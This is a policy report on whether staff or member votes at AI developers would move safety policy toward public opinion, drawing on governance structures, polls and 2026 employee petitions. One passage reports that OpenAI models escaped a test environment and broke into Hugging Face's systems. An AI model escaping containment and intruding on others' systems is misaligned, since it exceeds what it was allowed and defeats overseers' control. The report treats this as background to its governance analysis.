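# Whether staff and member votes bring AI developers' safety policy closer to public preferences

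## How AI developers set safety policy, and what internal democracy would change

AI developers are organisations that train and release general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google DeepMind. Each writes its own safety policy, which sets out how to test a model, when to release it, how to secure it against theft, what customers may use it for and when to pause. Governments have begun to require such policies but leave most of the content to the companies, and almost no one affected by the policies can vote on them.

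Internal democracy means any procedure that lets a company's staff or members vote on its decisions, whether the result is advisory or binding. Nathan Schneider, Divya Siddarth and Joal Stein argue for more of it in the Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code*, a set of proposals for AI companies, partly because staff have broader interests and values than executives and major shareholders do. But staff also know more about the technology than the public does, and many own shares whose price depends on it. Whether their votes would bring safety policy closer to what the public wants is an open question, and the answer depends partly on who controls that policy now.

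### What a safety policy contains

After a summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve AI companies published safety policies for their most advanced models. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve against 65 criteria that they adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They sort the contents of a policy into four parts:

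- **Risk identification** is the search for ways in which a model could do harm, including ways that nobody has yet listed.
- **Risk analysis and evaluation** sets the most risk that the company will accept and turns it into pairs of thresholds. A danger threshold might be a test result showing that a model can help a novice to make a biological weapon. Its partner is the strength of protection that the company must have in place once a model gets that far. A company that cannot provide the protection should pause development or release.
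- **Risk treatment** covers the protections themselves, such as security against theft of the model, and filters and monitoring against misuse.
- **Risk governance** settles who decides, who checks the decision and what outsiders get to see.

A vote could in principle touch any of these, but most of the texts give it little to take hold of. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, Cohere lowest, at 8, and the median was 18. No company reached 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept. For large steps such as a pause, most companies wrote that they "may consider" them or would act "as appropriate", and Stelling and colleagues found it unclear who held the final decision or a veto. Suppose staff voted for a stricter text and left those phrases in it. Management would go on deciding case by case, much as before. A staff vote therefore has to reach the people who use the discretion,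 and rewriting the document may not be enough. (The scores describe documents. A company may behave better or worse than its document.)

Safety policies are beginning to carry more legal weight. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their policies and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own policy, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. In the European Union, a developer can show that it complies with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires it to give the EU's AI Office a policy that meets set criteria. Staff or members voting on a safety policy would have to choose among options that satisfy such rules.

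A vote on public releases would also miss developers' internal use of their newest models, which sometimes begins long before they sell them. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expected the most capable systems to run first inside the companies that build them, and found no apparent governance of that use. They proposed that each company create an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board and an Internal Deployment Team to supervise it. Any electorate that wants a say over safety policy also needs a say over internal use, since a dangerous system can do damage without reaching a customer.

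### Who can change it today

Shareholders usually elect the directors, the directors choose and oversee the chief executive, and the chief executive hires everybody else. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) points out that only shareholders can elect, remove or sue directors, so company law ordinarily pushes a board towards shareholders' financial interests. One person or a small group can choose the board if they hold most of the votes, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together do at Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind.

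The chief executive and the board usually control an AI developer's safety policy. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, the chief executive or someone he designates makes final decisions on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group, and the board can reverse them. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in 2025, before the company rewrote it in February 2026, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer proposed amendments, and the board approved them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Neither company asked its staff to vote on amendments.

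The Long-Term Benefit Trust is Anthropic's main departure from the usual chain. It has seats for five trustees with no financial interest in the company, and it holds a single Class T share, which pays nothing. That share lets the trustees elect and remove the directors who fill a majority of the board's seats. The trustees also receive advance notice of certain board actions that could materially affect the business or its organisation, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Libnanews' *Anthropic*, an account of the final prospectus for the company's stock market listing on 19 November 2026, explains that the trustees appoint and advise while the board keeps charge of strategy. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* states that they cannot dismiss the chief executive.

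So trustees who thought a planned release reckless could stop it only indirectly. They could warn the board and, if it ignored them, replace the directors they elect. The new majority could then stop the release, amend the policy or change the chief executive. The threat of replacing directors is strong but clumsy, and it suits a crisis better than a dispute over the wording of a testing rule. Anthropic intended this. In 2023 it expected the trustees to stay out of ordinary commercial strategy and focus on extreme events and long-range risks.

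Nobody outside the Trust elects the trustees. Anthropic's board picked the first five for one-year terms after a year-long search, and gave the trustees the right to choose their successors. In October 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) listed four trustees, with one seat empty. The chair, Neil Buddy Shah, was the only one left from the original five, and the other three were Richard Fontaine, Ben Bernanke and Christopher Stubbs. Under the 2023 design, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority was to rise as the Trust's power grew.

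Anthropic's seven co-founders control most of what the Trust does not. Their jointly owned company, Founder LLC, holds the single Class F share, which carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. However many Class A shares the company issues, this share always has slightly more votes than all of them combined (about 1.004 times as many). The founders' stake in the company's value is much smaller. Lichtenberg reports that each founder holds about 240 million Class A shares and that a separate block of 846.8 million shares is about 5 per cent of the company, which implies that the seven together own roughly a tenth.

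The founders already use a small internal democracy to decide how to vote that share. Each has one vote inside Founder LLC, and a majority normally decides, though some decisions need more votes. Four founders who agree can outvote every other shareholder. When no majority forms, the share is generally split in the same proportions as the Class A holders' votes. The arrangement winds down once there have been fewer than three eligible founders for 90 days.

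Other staff also have a modest role in the structure. NDTV Profit describes a Class E share for employees other than the co-founders, which pays nothing and carries votes on limited matters. An earlier report, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026), relayed an account in The Information that these shares would break ties on some corporate issues. A tie-breaking vote gives staff power only when the larger blocs are deadlocked, and shareholder votes affect safety policy indirectly, through the directors. In October 2026, The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported that the safety and risk committee of Anthropic's board consisted of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, neither of whom is on the company's staff.

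At OpenAI, a non-profit holds the equivalent position. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation like Anthropic, which means its directors may lawfully weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. The non-profit that had controlled the business became the OpenAI Foundation. By OpenAI's account of the reorganisation, the Foundation appoints all the directors of OpenAI Group and can remove them at any time, although it held only about 26 per cent of the equity. Under commitments that OpenAI made to the attorneys general of Delaware and California, the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model. The Foundation can therefore intervene more directly in a single safety decision than Anthropic's trustees can. Like those trustees, the Foundation's board is not elected by the company's staff or the public.

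### The forms of internal democracy

Workers and members in other organisations can take part in decisions in many ways. The table lists these from weakest to strongest, by how far the result binds those in charge.

| Form | Who has a say, and how | What the company must do | At AI developers now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petition | Staff sign a demand that colleagues wrote | Nothing | Exists; staff at Google and OpenAI have used it |
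| Staff survey | Staff answer questions that management chose | Nothing, unless it promised to follow the answers | Possible anywhere; advisory |
| Works council | Staff elect a body with legal rights | Inform and consult it; on some subjects, obtain its consent | Only where national law requires one, as in France and Germany |
| Union agreement | A union bargains for staff, who often vote on the deal | Keep to the contract | A campaign at Google DeepMind; no known agreement on safety policy |
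| Elected board seats | Staff elect some of the directors | Count those directors' votes on everything the board decides | Proposal |
| Worker cooperative | Each worker-member has one vote for the board | Answer to its workforce as its owners | Proposal |
| Member vote in an association | Members, who need not be staff, vote on the rules themselves | Apply the result, as its statutes require | Proposal |

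The order reflects formal rights, and actual pressure can differ. A petition is not binding, but if most of a research team signs it and could quickly find work elsewhere, it may move a chief executive faster than a works council with a right to be consulted. Works councils have their strongest rights over working conditions such as hours, pay systems and the monitoring of staff, and these rights mostly do not cover rules about when to release a model. A union contract could in theory include such a rule if the employer agreed to bargain over it.

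Anthropic's Class E share does not fit neatly into any row. It is a formal vote, which puts it above a survey, but it covers limited matters and does not give staff directors of their own. A Collective Intelligence Project proposal would go much further, creating worker-run committees with a say over decisions that management now makes alone. It cites codetermination, the German system in which workers elect some members of a company's board, and would include support and quality-assurance staff as well as elite engineers. Its example of a company that built staff power into its shares is Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology firm that created a class of employee stock with ten votes a share when it went public in 2021. According to the proposal, employees there are expected to gain majority control over the board in time.

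Ginkgo's scheme, however, allocates votes by shares, whereas each member of a cooperative gets one vote. Under share voting, an early employee with a large holding outweighs dozens of recent recruits and also has the most to lose from a delayed product. The same workforce could therefore reach opposite decisions under the two systems, even though a company using either could claim to have given its workers power.

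Schneider, Siddarth and Stein, who make this proposal, also warn that employees do not always have the information they need and cannot be counted on to act in the public interest when a small elite among them stands to collect large sums. Anthropic's explanation of why it wanted a trust gives a more general reason for doubt. It concerns externalities, the costs and benefits of a decision that fall on people who took no part in it. Customers, suppliers and workers deal with the company directly and can bargain for terms that reflect their costs. The general public has no contract with the company and cannot bargain. On that reasoning, a staff vote strengthens a group that already had some leverage but does not give the public any. It helps the public only if staff preferences are closer to the public's than management's are. Some proposals address this gap by giving outsiders votes of their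 own. For example, a dual-majority board, on which investors' and workers' representatives must both approve major decisions, could be widened to include the public.

### A yardstick for "closer to the public"

To test whether a vote helps, place safety policies on a line from 0, the least cautious, to 10, the most cautious. Let $s$ be the company's policy before the vote, $v$ the policy after it, and $p$ the point that the public prefers, taken as the middle answer from a representative sample of a stated population. The vote has moved policy toward the public if

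$$|v-p| < |s-p|,$$

that is, if the new policy lies nearer to the public's point than the old one did.

A staff vote can bring safety policy closer to public preferences even if staff disagree sharply with the public, provided they disagree less than management does. Suppose the company's policy is at 3 on a numerical scale and the public's preference is at 6. A vote for 5 closes two-thirds of the gap. A vote for 8 overshoots but still reduces the gap from three points to two. Any result between 3 and 9 brings policy closer to the public's preference, while a result below 3 or above 9 moves it further away.

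Evidence seldom measures how far a policy is from public preferences. A poll may show that the public wants more testing than a company does, but not how much more. Even so, a new policy is closer to public preferences on any reasonable scale if it falls between the old policy and what the public wants, and further away if it moves in the opposite direction. We need to judge the size of the gaps only when the new policy overshoots what the public wants.

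A safety policy also covers several subjects. Staff might vote to bar military customers but also vote against delaying a release. A single score would hide that difference, so testing before release, security, permitted uses and pausing should each be scored separately. Because published policies leave so much discretion, what the company does is a better guide to $s$ and $v$ than what it publishes. The old policy is a fair starting point only if management would have kept it. If management was about to tighten the rules anyway, the change can't be credited to the vote.

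Whether a vote brings policy closer to public preferences also depends on which public is meant. The median answer may differ among Americans, Europeans and the world as a whole, so a vote at a Californian company could move its policy closer to one and further from another.

### What people want and what would serve them

This report measures how far a policy is from public opinion. The public interest, $b$, is the policy on the line that would in fact turn out best for people, given what the technology can do and what people would lose if it were delayed. Public opinion can differ from $b$ because most people have little reason to study model evaluations, so a vote can bring policy close to one and leave it far from the other.

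Suppose that, on a scale where higher numbers mean more caution, a company's policy is at 3, the public wants 6, and the best policy is 4. The public might want too much caution because people overrate some danger and underrate the medical benefits they would forgo. If staff vote for 7, the company ends up two steps closer to public opinion but two steps further from the public interest. The public can also be wrong in the other direction. If the public is content with 2, the company is at 3, and the best policy is 6 because of a hazard that only insiders have seen, a staff vote for 5 takes the company two steps further from public opinion but two steps closer to the best policy.

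Anthropic's existing structure is meant to serve the public's interest rather than follow its preferences. According to the prospectus, as reported in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, the board must balance shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the company's stated public purpose. This does not require directors to consult polls. The trustees likewise serve a purpose and have no constituents. Someone must still judge what the public interest requires, and the Collective Intelligence Project concedes that experts dispute whether fast innovation or caution serves it better. It is therefore hard for outsiders to check a claim to act in the public's interest, whether a trustee or a staff majority makes it.

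Public opinion is easier to measure than public interest. A pollster can estimate $p$ within weeks, but nobody can observe $b$ until the effects of a release have played out, which for the gravest risks is too late to correct the policy. The first test of a voting procedure therefore has to be how close the resulting policy is to public opinion. How close it is to the public interest is a rougher second test, which relies on evidence about what the voters know and what they stand to gain.

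## What the public wants on AI safety and what staff want

Large majorities of Americans tell pollsters they want AI tested and regulated, even if that slows development somewhat. It is much harder to establish what AI developers' staff want, because no pollster appears to have published a representative survey of them. The evidence comes from surveys of AI experts, most of whom work elsewhere, and from open letters and resignations, which show what the most motivated employees think.

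### What Americans tell pollsters

In spring 2025 Gallup polled about 3,100 American adults for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that works on technological competition with China. It asked whether they would rather keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty per cent chose the rules and 9 per cent chose speed.

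Support falls somewhat when pollsters mention a race with other countries, but a majority remains. *AI safety measures win over 70% of voters in Iowa and Ohio* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a poll by Inquire, a firm run by the Republican pollster Rob Schmidt. Inquire surveyed 501 likely voters in Iowa and 504 in Ohio from 19 to 22 October 2026. In both states, 67 per cent wanted "reasonable" safety rules for AI, even if the country sometimes lost its lead over others as a result, while 24 per cent in Iowa and 26 per cent in Ohio preferred to put innovation first with fewer rules. Republicans also favoured safety rules, but by smaller margins of 50 to 39 per cent in Iowa and 56 to 38 per cent in Ohio. The poll covered only two states, and Inquire does not name in its memo who paid for it.

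Inquire also found that 85 per cent of Iowans and 87 per cent of Ohioans favoured government safety testing before release. All ten proposals it tested had at least 73 per cent support in each state.

Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is the most useful source on government rules and trust because Pew also put the same questions to experts. Pew surveyed 5,410 US adults from 12 to 18 August 2024. Fifty-eight per cent worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far. Fifty-nine per cent had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 62 per cent had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively.

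Many Americans therefore doubt AI companies and want the government to regulate them, but also doubt that it can write good rules. Pollsters do not seem to have asked whether Americans would trust the companies' staff more than their executives.

Later polls found similar concern. The Brighter Side's *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI* describes a national survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center of the University of Pennsylvania, in which majorities across party lines said that government had not done enough to regulate AI. For *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), Slingshot Strategies asked 1,087 US adults open questions instead of multiple-choice ones, such as how they felt about AI in general, and recorded their spoken answers from 23 March to 3 April 2026. Concern was widespread there too, among people who used AI and saw its potential. Because respondents answered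 in their own words, it is less likely that pollsters created the concern by listing it as an option.

The public would therefore want a company that tests little and releases quickly to be more cautious. None of these pollsters asked how many weeks of testing a model needs, or how much risk of a disaster is too much. The results also don't show what people think about the parts of a safety policy that few have heard of, such as a company's internal use of a model before release.

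### How wording changes the answer

Voters' answers to two of Inquire's questions depended heavily on what each question mentioned. When asked about government testing alone, 85 per cent of voters in Iowa and 87 per cent in Ohio approved. When the same voters were asked in the same week to choose between safety measures and innovation, in a question that mentioned the global race, 67 per cent in each state chose safety.

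The comparison is imperfect because the first question was about one specific measure and the second about a general stance. The second also described the safety measures as "reasonable", which probably raised support. Still, support most likely fell because the second question mentioned something people might have to give up, while the test in the first seemed to have no downside.

The lower number is the better guide for judging a vote inside a company, because staff who vote to delay a release know that a rival may get ahead, that customers may leave and that the product may have been useful. If a company compares their answer with a poll that mentions none of this, staff will look less cautious than the public even when both groups would accept the same trade-offs.

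### Opinion in different countries

Americans are more worried about AI than people in most other countries polled. In spring 2025 Pew asked people in 25 countries whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. About 50 per cent in the US and Italy were more concerned than excited, compared with a median of 34 per cent across all 25 countries and 16 per cent in South Korea.

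In a 2023 survey by Britain's Office for National Statistics, 28 per cent said that AI's risks outweighed its benefits. Questions about risks and benefits, or about excitement and unease, don't measure what people want a company to do. A Korean who is excited about AI may still want strict testing, and an American who is uneasy about it may not want a particular product delayed. The figures therefore show that the mood differs between countries, but not how cautious each country's public wants AI companies to be.

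### Experts who answered the same questions

Alongside its public poll, Pew surveyed 1,013 AI experts in the US between August and October 2024, whom it found among authors and presenters at AI conferences. The experts were far more optimistic about AI than the public. Fifty-six per cent expected it to have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years, against 17 per cent of the public. Only 15 per cent were more concerned than excited, against 51 per cent of the public.

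Although the experts in Pew's survey felt more positive about AI than the public did, the two groups nearly agreed on policy. Fifty-six per cent of the experts and 58 per cent of the public worried more about too little regulation than too much. Fifty-five per cent of the experts and 59 per cent of the public had little or no confidence in companies to act responsibly.

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) cites a study in which US voters and AI experts both favoured regulation, but the public thought large-scale harms to society were more likely and more serious. People can support the same rule for different reasons. An expert may support testing because she has seen models fail, while a voter may support it because he fears for elections or his job.

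*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of researchers from many countries who had recently posted AI research papers, with 4,260 usable responses collected in June and July 2024. Eighty-seven per cent of the researchers thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57 per cent of the British public in the Office for National Statistics poll. But when both groups picked from a list of possible harms, they agreed on the top three: disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime.

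O'Donovan and colleagues also summarise an earlier comparison in which Bao and colleagues sorted 2,352 AI scientists by how they saw both the risks and the benefits of AI. About 41 per cent saw both as high, roughly twice the share among the public. This helps to explain how optimists can want regulation, since someone with that view could consistently work on AI every day and want it tested rigorously.

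Experts and the public disagree about some rules. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) compared AI researchers' and the public's views on the same proposals for AI that might have feelings or experiences of its own. On a scale where zero is neutral and positive numbers mean agreement, the public averaged 0.81 for passing regulation now, while researchers averaged −0.09. The public also leaned towards governments discouraging such systems (0.30), and researchers leaned against it (−0.53). The two groups were much closer on regulating once such systems exist or soon will, with the public at 0.01 and researchers at −0.10. They disagreed largely about acting early, which shows that people can agree some regulation is needed but disagree about when it should start. The topic is unusual, and these numbers should not be applied to testing or security, because most safety policy deals with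 more immediate hazards.

### How far experts can stand in for staff

Most AI experts do not work at an AI developer. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 77 per cent of respondents worked in universities or research organisations. The remaining 23 per cent worked in the public sector or in industry, which included firms of every kind. Only 7.6 per cent of the people invited responded.

Experts' views on some questions differ by where they work. Researchers in firms were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. In Pew's survey, 39 per cent of experts at private companies had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 60 per cent of experts at universities and 59 per cent of the public. The full expert sample therefore probably makes staff look closer to the public on trust than they are.

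On other questions, where researchers worked made little difference. O'Donovan and colleagues asked whether AI companies should need explicit permission to train models on people's text and images. Forty-three per cent of industry researchers and 47 per cent of academics said yes, a difference that was not statistically significant. Among the British public, 37 per cent said yes, but a quarter answered "don't know". Company researchers therefore backed this restriction on their own industry at least as often as the public did.

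A large developer also employs many non-researchers, such as salespeople, recruiters, lawyers and customer-support staff. They would be included in a company-wide vote, but surveys of people who write papers leave them out. Their views might be closer to the public's because they have had no technical training, or further away because they spend their days selling the product, but there is no good evidence either way.

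Even among specialists, views on AI risk seem to vary by job. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 people, grouped as safety researchers, academics and industry professionals. Seventy-eight per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but many did not know the basic ideas of safety research, and those who knew them least tended to be the least worried. A vote among a safety team could therefore produce quite a different result from one among the whole engineering staff.

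*Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) is the nearest thing to a survey of developers on their own safety practices. It reports the views of 51 specialists at leading AI developers, universities and civil-society groups on 50 practices that developers might adopt. Ninety-eight per cent agreed that developers should assess risks before release, test for dangerous capabilities and let outsiders audit their models. Respondents from the developers agreed with the proposals slightly more, on average, than the others. But the survey team chose to invite leading figures in safety and governance. The team also asked whether companies should test at all, which nearly everybody accepts, but not what should happen if a test delays a profitable release.

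Another problem with this evidence is its age, as the large surveys date from 2024. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Staff opinion may have shifted a great deal since then, but the only evidence from that period is letters and statements by individuals.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

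The largest public expression of staff opinion came in the week after that disclosure. *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement by employees of several AI companies published on 28 July 2026, warns that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone can understand or control. It adds that competition discourages each company and each country from slowing down alone. The signers want the US government to back work with other countries on technical and political ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

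The signers want governments to have a way to slow AI development later. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out that the text does not call for a stop or a pause. The signers also request nothing of their own employers. Some headlines suggested a broader request. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, described the signers' request as a call to slow AI development so that safety measures could catch up.

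The number of signatures rose quickly. One copy of the site shows 1,171, and Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, later recorded 1,324. Many signers were senior. They included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and four of his co-founders; Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer; and Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta's AI laboratory. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence, was on the later list.

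Anthropic supported the petition outright. OpenAI told CNN that it agreed with potentially pacing development and hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Google was more guarded, and *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* (Metz and Ghaffary) quotes only a general statement from the company about developing AI safely. Meta declined to comment to CNN.

In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the newsletter writer thezvi reproduces Andrew Trask's estimate of the share of each workforce that signed. Trask divided the signatures on the site by the number of employees LinkedIn showed on 28 July.

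| Company | Share who signed | Employees on LinkedIn | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,567 | 546 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,473 | 350 |
| Google / DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,219 | 199 |
| Together | about 4% | 26,259 | 1,095 |

The figures are rough, partly because LinkedIn counts depend on people keeping their profiles up to date. The Google row is the least reliable. Its signers include people from other parts of Google, such as the cloud business, but its headcount is far too small to cover the whole company, so the true share of Google's workforce must be much lower than 1.9 per cent. The threefold difference between Anthropic and OpenAI is more reliable.

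### Why signatures do not reveal the median employee's view

The median employee is the one in the middle when a company's employees are ranked from least to most cautious. A petition counts only people on one side of a question who cared enough to act. It leaves out opponents, people who agreed but were busy, people who feared for their jobs and people who never saw it.

At Anthropic, 90.2 per cent of employees had not signed when Trask counted. For the signers' position to have a majority, about 45 per cent of the non-signers would have to share it. At OpenAI the figure is about 48 per cent. Both are quite possible, and so is a large majority the other way. (The Future of Life Institute's letter for a moratorium on superintelligence, which Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* puts at over 50,000 signatories, is just as uninformative about the median member of the public.)

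Signing was also unusually easy for Anthropic's staff because their chief executive had signed and the company endorsed the text. Some employees may have signed partly to be associated with the other signers, in which case the count overstates how strongly staff agreed. But many signers still felt exposed. A copy of the list saved on 28 July by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. If nearly a quarter of the people willing to sign wanted their names hidden, others probably agreed with the text but did not sign.

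Staff at these companies have been afraid to speak out before. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published an open letter about this fear, six of them anonymously. The Hill reported that they complained of broad confidentiality agreements, which stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be failing to address those concerns. A secret ballot would remove part of that fear, so its result could differ from a petition's.

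Even the people who signed disagree about policy. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote that he did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred having a plan to panicking. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wanted to prepare for an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. These three could easily give different answers if asked how long to hold back a model.

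thezvi praises the drafting for exactly this breadth. The text lets people sign without saying how grave the danger is or whether the time to slow down has come. That is sensible in a petition, where the aim is to gather names, but it makes the result hard to read as a measure of opinion.

The most serious difficulty is that the statement concerns governments and the whole industry, while a company vote would concern only that company. An employee could sign the statement and later vote against delaying her company's next model without contradicting herself, because she may believe that everyone should slow down together but that her employer should not slow down alone. The statement describes the pressure that produces this combination of views.

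A company could learn much more about what its staff want within weeks by asking a random sample of employees Gallup's question on speed and a few questions about its own testing rules. An outside firm could collect the answers anonymously, and the company could publish the results with the wording of the questions.

### The warnings of September 2026

Public warnings from staff grew sharper in early September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*). He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic.

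Others then spoke out while keeping their jobs. According to a New York Times article republished in The Irish Times, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Julie Steele of OpenAI said companies needed to slow down. Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he was worried AI would kill everyone, through near-term risks, long-term risks or both.

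The article is based on interviews with a dozen employees across the companies. Six of them said that some workers were now urging top executives to pause development until proper safeguards existed. This demand is stronger than the one in July and was addressed to the employers. At Anthropic, one employee wrote in a group chat that Coxon had said "what we've all been saying". The remark is evidence of opinion in that chat, but its members had chosen to be in it, and the company has thousands of other employees.

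Some workers have started to organise. The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which the former OpenAI employee Pamela Mishkin announced that same week, wants stronger safeguards and aims to help workers together "hold a company to its safety commitments". Mishkin suggested that people at AI companies might be wondering whether to leave, and encouraged those who stay to think about how to use their leverage. Unlike a petition, the coalition could one day provide a standing group that can ask its members what they want, but those members would still be concerned staff rather than a cross-section of the workforce.

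The September statements by Coxon, Hubinger, Steele and Kirsch show that some signers of the July text held much stronger views than the text itself, and perhaps that their views had hardened. Because all four had already signed in July, their statements are not evidence that support had spread to more employees.

Management was also moving toward a slowdown. That week Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, and Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace. But Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that the Trump administration saw slowing down as a threat in itself because China would not pause. By then, a staff vote for a coordinated slowdown would have endorsed a position the chief executives had already taken in public. It was unclear whether staff would go further than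 management and accept a pause without their rivals. The reports identify some employees who would, but don't indicate how many.

A quieter majority of staff may be less worried. Early in 2026, Axios judged that most people at these companies remained confident that they could steer the technology without damage to society or large job losses. This was a journalist's impression from months before the Hugging Face attack, so it is not conclusive. But the September reports may overrepresent worried employees if reporters sought them out.

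Staff may worry about different things than the public does. The September warnings were mostly about losing control of AI and about human extinction. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers in 2024 to name their single biggest worry, about 3 per cent named an existential risk, while 11 per cent named malicious use and 9 per cent misinformation. The 3 per cent excludes researchers for whom extinction was a secondary worry. The British public's top concerns were disinformation, data use and cybercrime. An outspoken group of staff could therefore persuade a company to be very careful about self-improving systems without getting it to address the public's more everyday concerns.

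### Staff, employers and pollsters on SB 1047

California's 2024 AI safety bill, SB 1047, is the best example so far of staff and employers taking sides on the same proposal. It would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety protocol and be able to shut a model down, and the state's attorney general could have sued over catastrophic harm.

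OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047. Anthropic asked for changes, and after legislators made some of them, it told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. In September 2024, more than 100 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI signed a letter asking Newsom to approve the bill. They argued that it was feasible and appropriate for companies to test whether their most powerful models could cause severe harm. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September.

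Polls of Californians on the bill gave conflicting results. The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, described the bill as requiring safety tests and making developers liable for catastrophic harm if they had not taken precautions. In July it found 59 per cent in support. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, told people that it would create a new regulatory agency, could penalise small start-ups and might drive companies out of the state. In August it found 28 per cent in support and 46 per cent against. Few Californians are likely to have read the bill, so each poll largely measured reactions to its own description.

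If the AI Policy Institute's wording was closer to the bill's real effect, the signers at OpenAI, Google and Meta sided with the public against their employers, and a staff vote would do the most to bring company policy closer to public opinion. If the Chamber's wording was closer, the signers were further from the public than management was. The AI Policy Institute's description is fairer, because liability and testing were central to the bill, whereas the flight of companies was a prediction. Neither poll measured what an informed Californian would have decided.

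The letter has the same weakness as the one in 2026. A hundred signatures from companies with tens of thousands of employees don't show what the median employee wanted, and some of the signers had already left and would have had no vote. But signing this letter was riskier, because signers at three of the companies publicly contradicted their employer on a specific law. That is stronger evidence of conviction than signing alongside the chief executive. It also shows that some staff disagreed with management, and in which direction.

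### Who joins and who leaves

The people who can vote at a company are those it hired and who stayed. Hiring and departures both affect the mix of opinions among voters, and each can shift it in either direction.

People who think that building advanced AI is reckless will usually not apply to an AI developer, while those who expect it to cure diseases or simply like the work might. Staff are therefore already more optimistic than the public when they are hired. This may account for part of what O'Donovan and colleagues found about researchers in firms, but working there could also have changed their minds, and one survey cannot separate the two explanations.

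Yet some people apply because they are afraid. Xerxes Dotiwalla of Google DeepMind explained his signature in July by saying that he had devoted his career to AI safety because highly capable AI could go very well or very badly. A company with a reputation for caution attracts more such recruits. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and Jan Leike, who had led safety research at OpenAI, joined them in 2024 after criticising OpenAI's priorities. Moves like his make Anthropic's staff more cautious and OpenAI's less so. This sorting could explain why the share who signed was about three times as large at Anthropic as at OpenAI, although another explanation is that Amodei himself signed.

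Departures work in the same way. On the earlier scale, where 10 is the most cautious, eleven employees might have preferences of 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 9. The middle one wants 5. If the two at 9 resign in protest, the middle of the remaining nine is 4. If the two least cautious leave for a rival with fewer rules instead, it rises to 6. If the public wants 6, the protest resignations move the staff further from public opinion, while the departures to the rival bring them level with it. Two people are a large share of a staff of eleven, however, and a single resignation like Coxon's barely moves the middle of a workforce of more than 5,000.

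A resignation can change the result of a staff ballot by more than one vote if it influences the people who remain. Coxon gave up his own vote in any future ballot when he left, but the discussions that followed may have made his former colleagues more cautious, or at least more willing to admit that they already were. Mishkin's question about leaving or staying involves the same trade-off, since a cautious employee who leaves can speak more freely but loses the chance to vote in any ballot held later.

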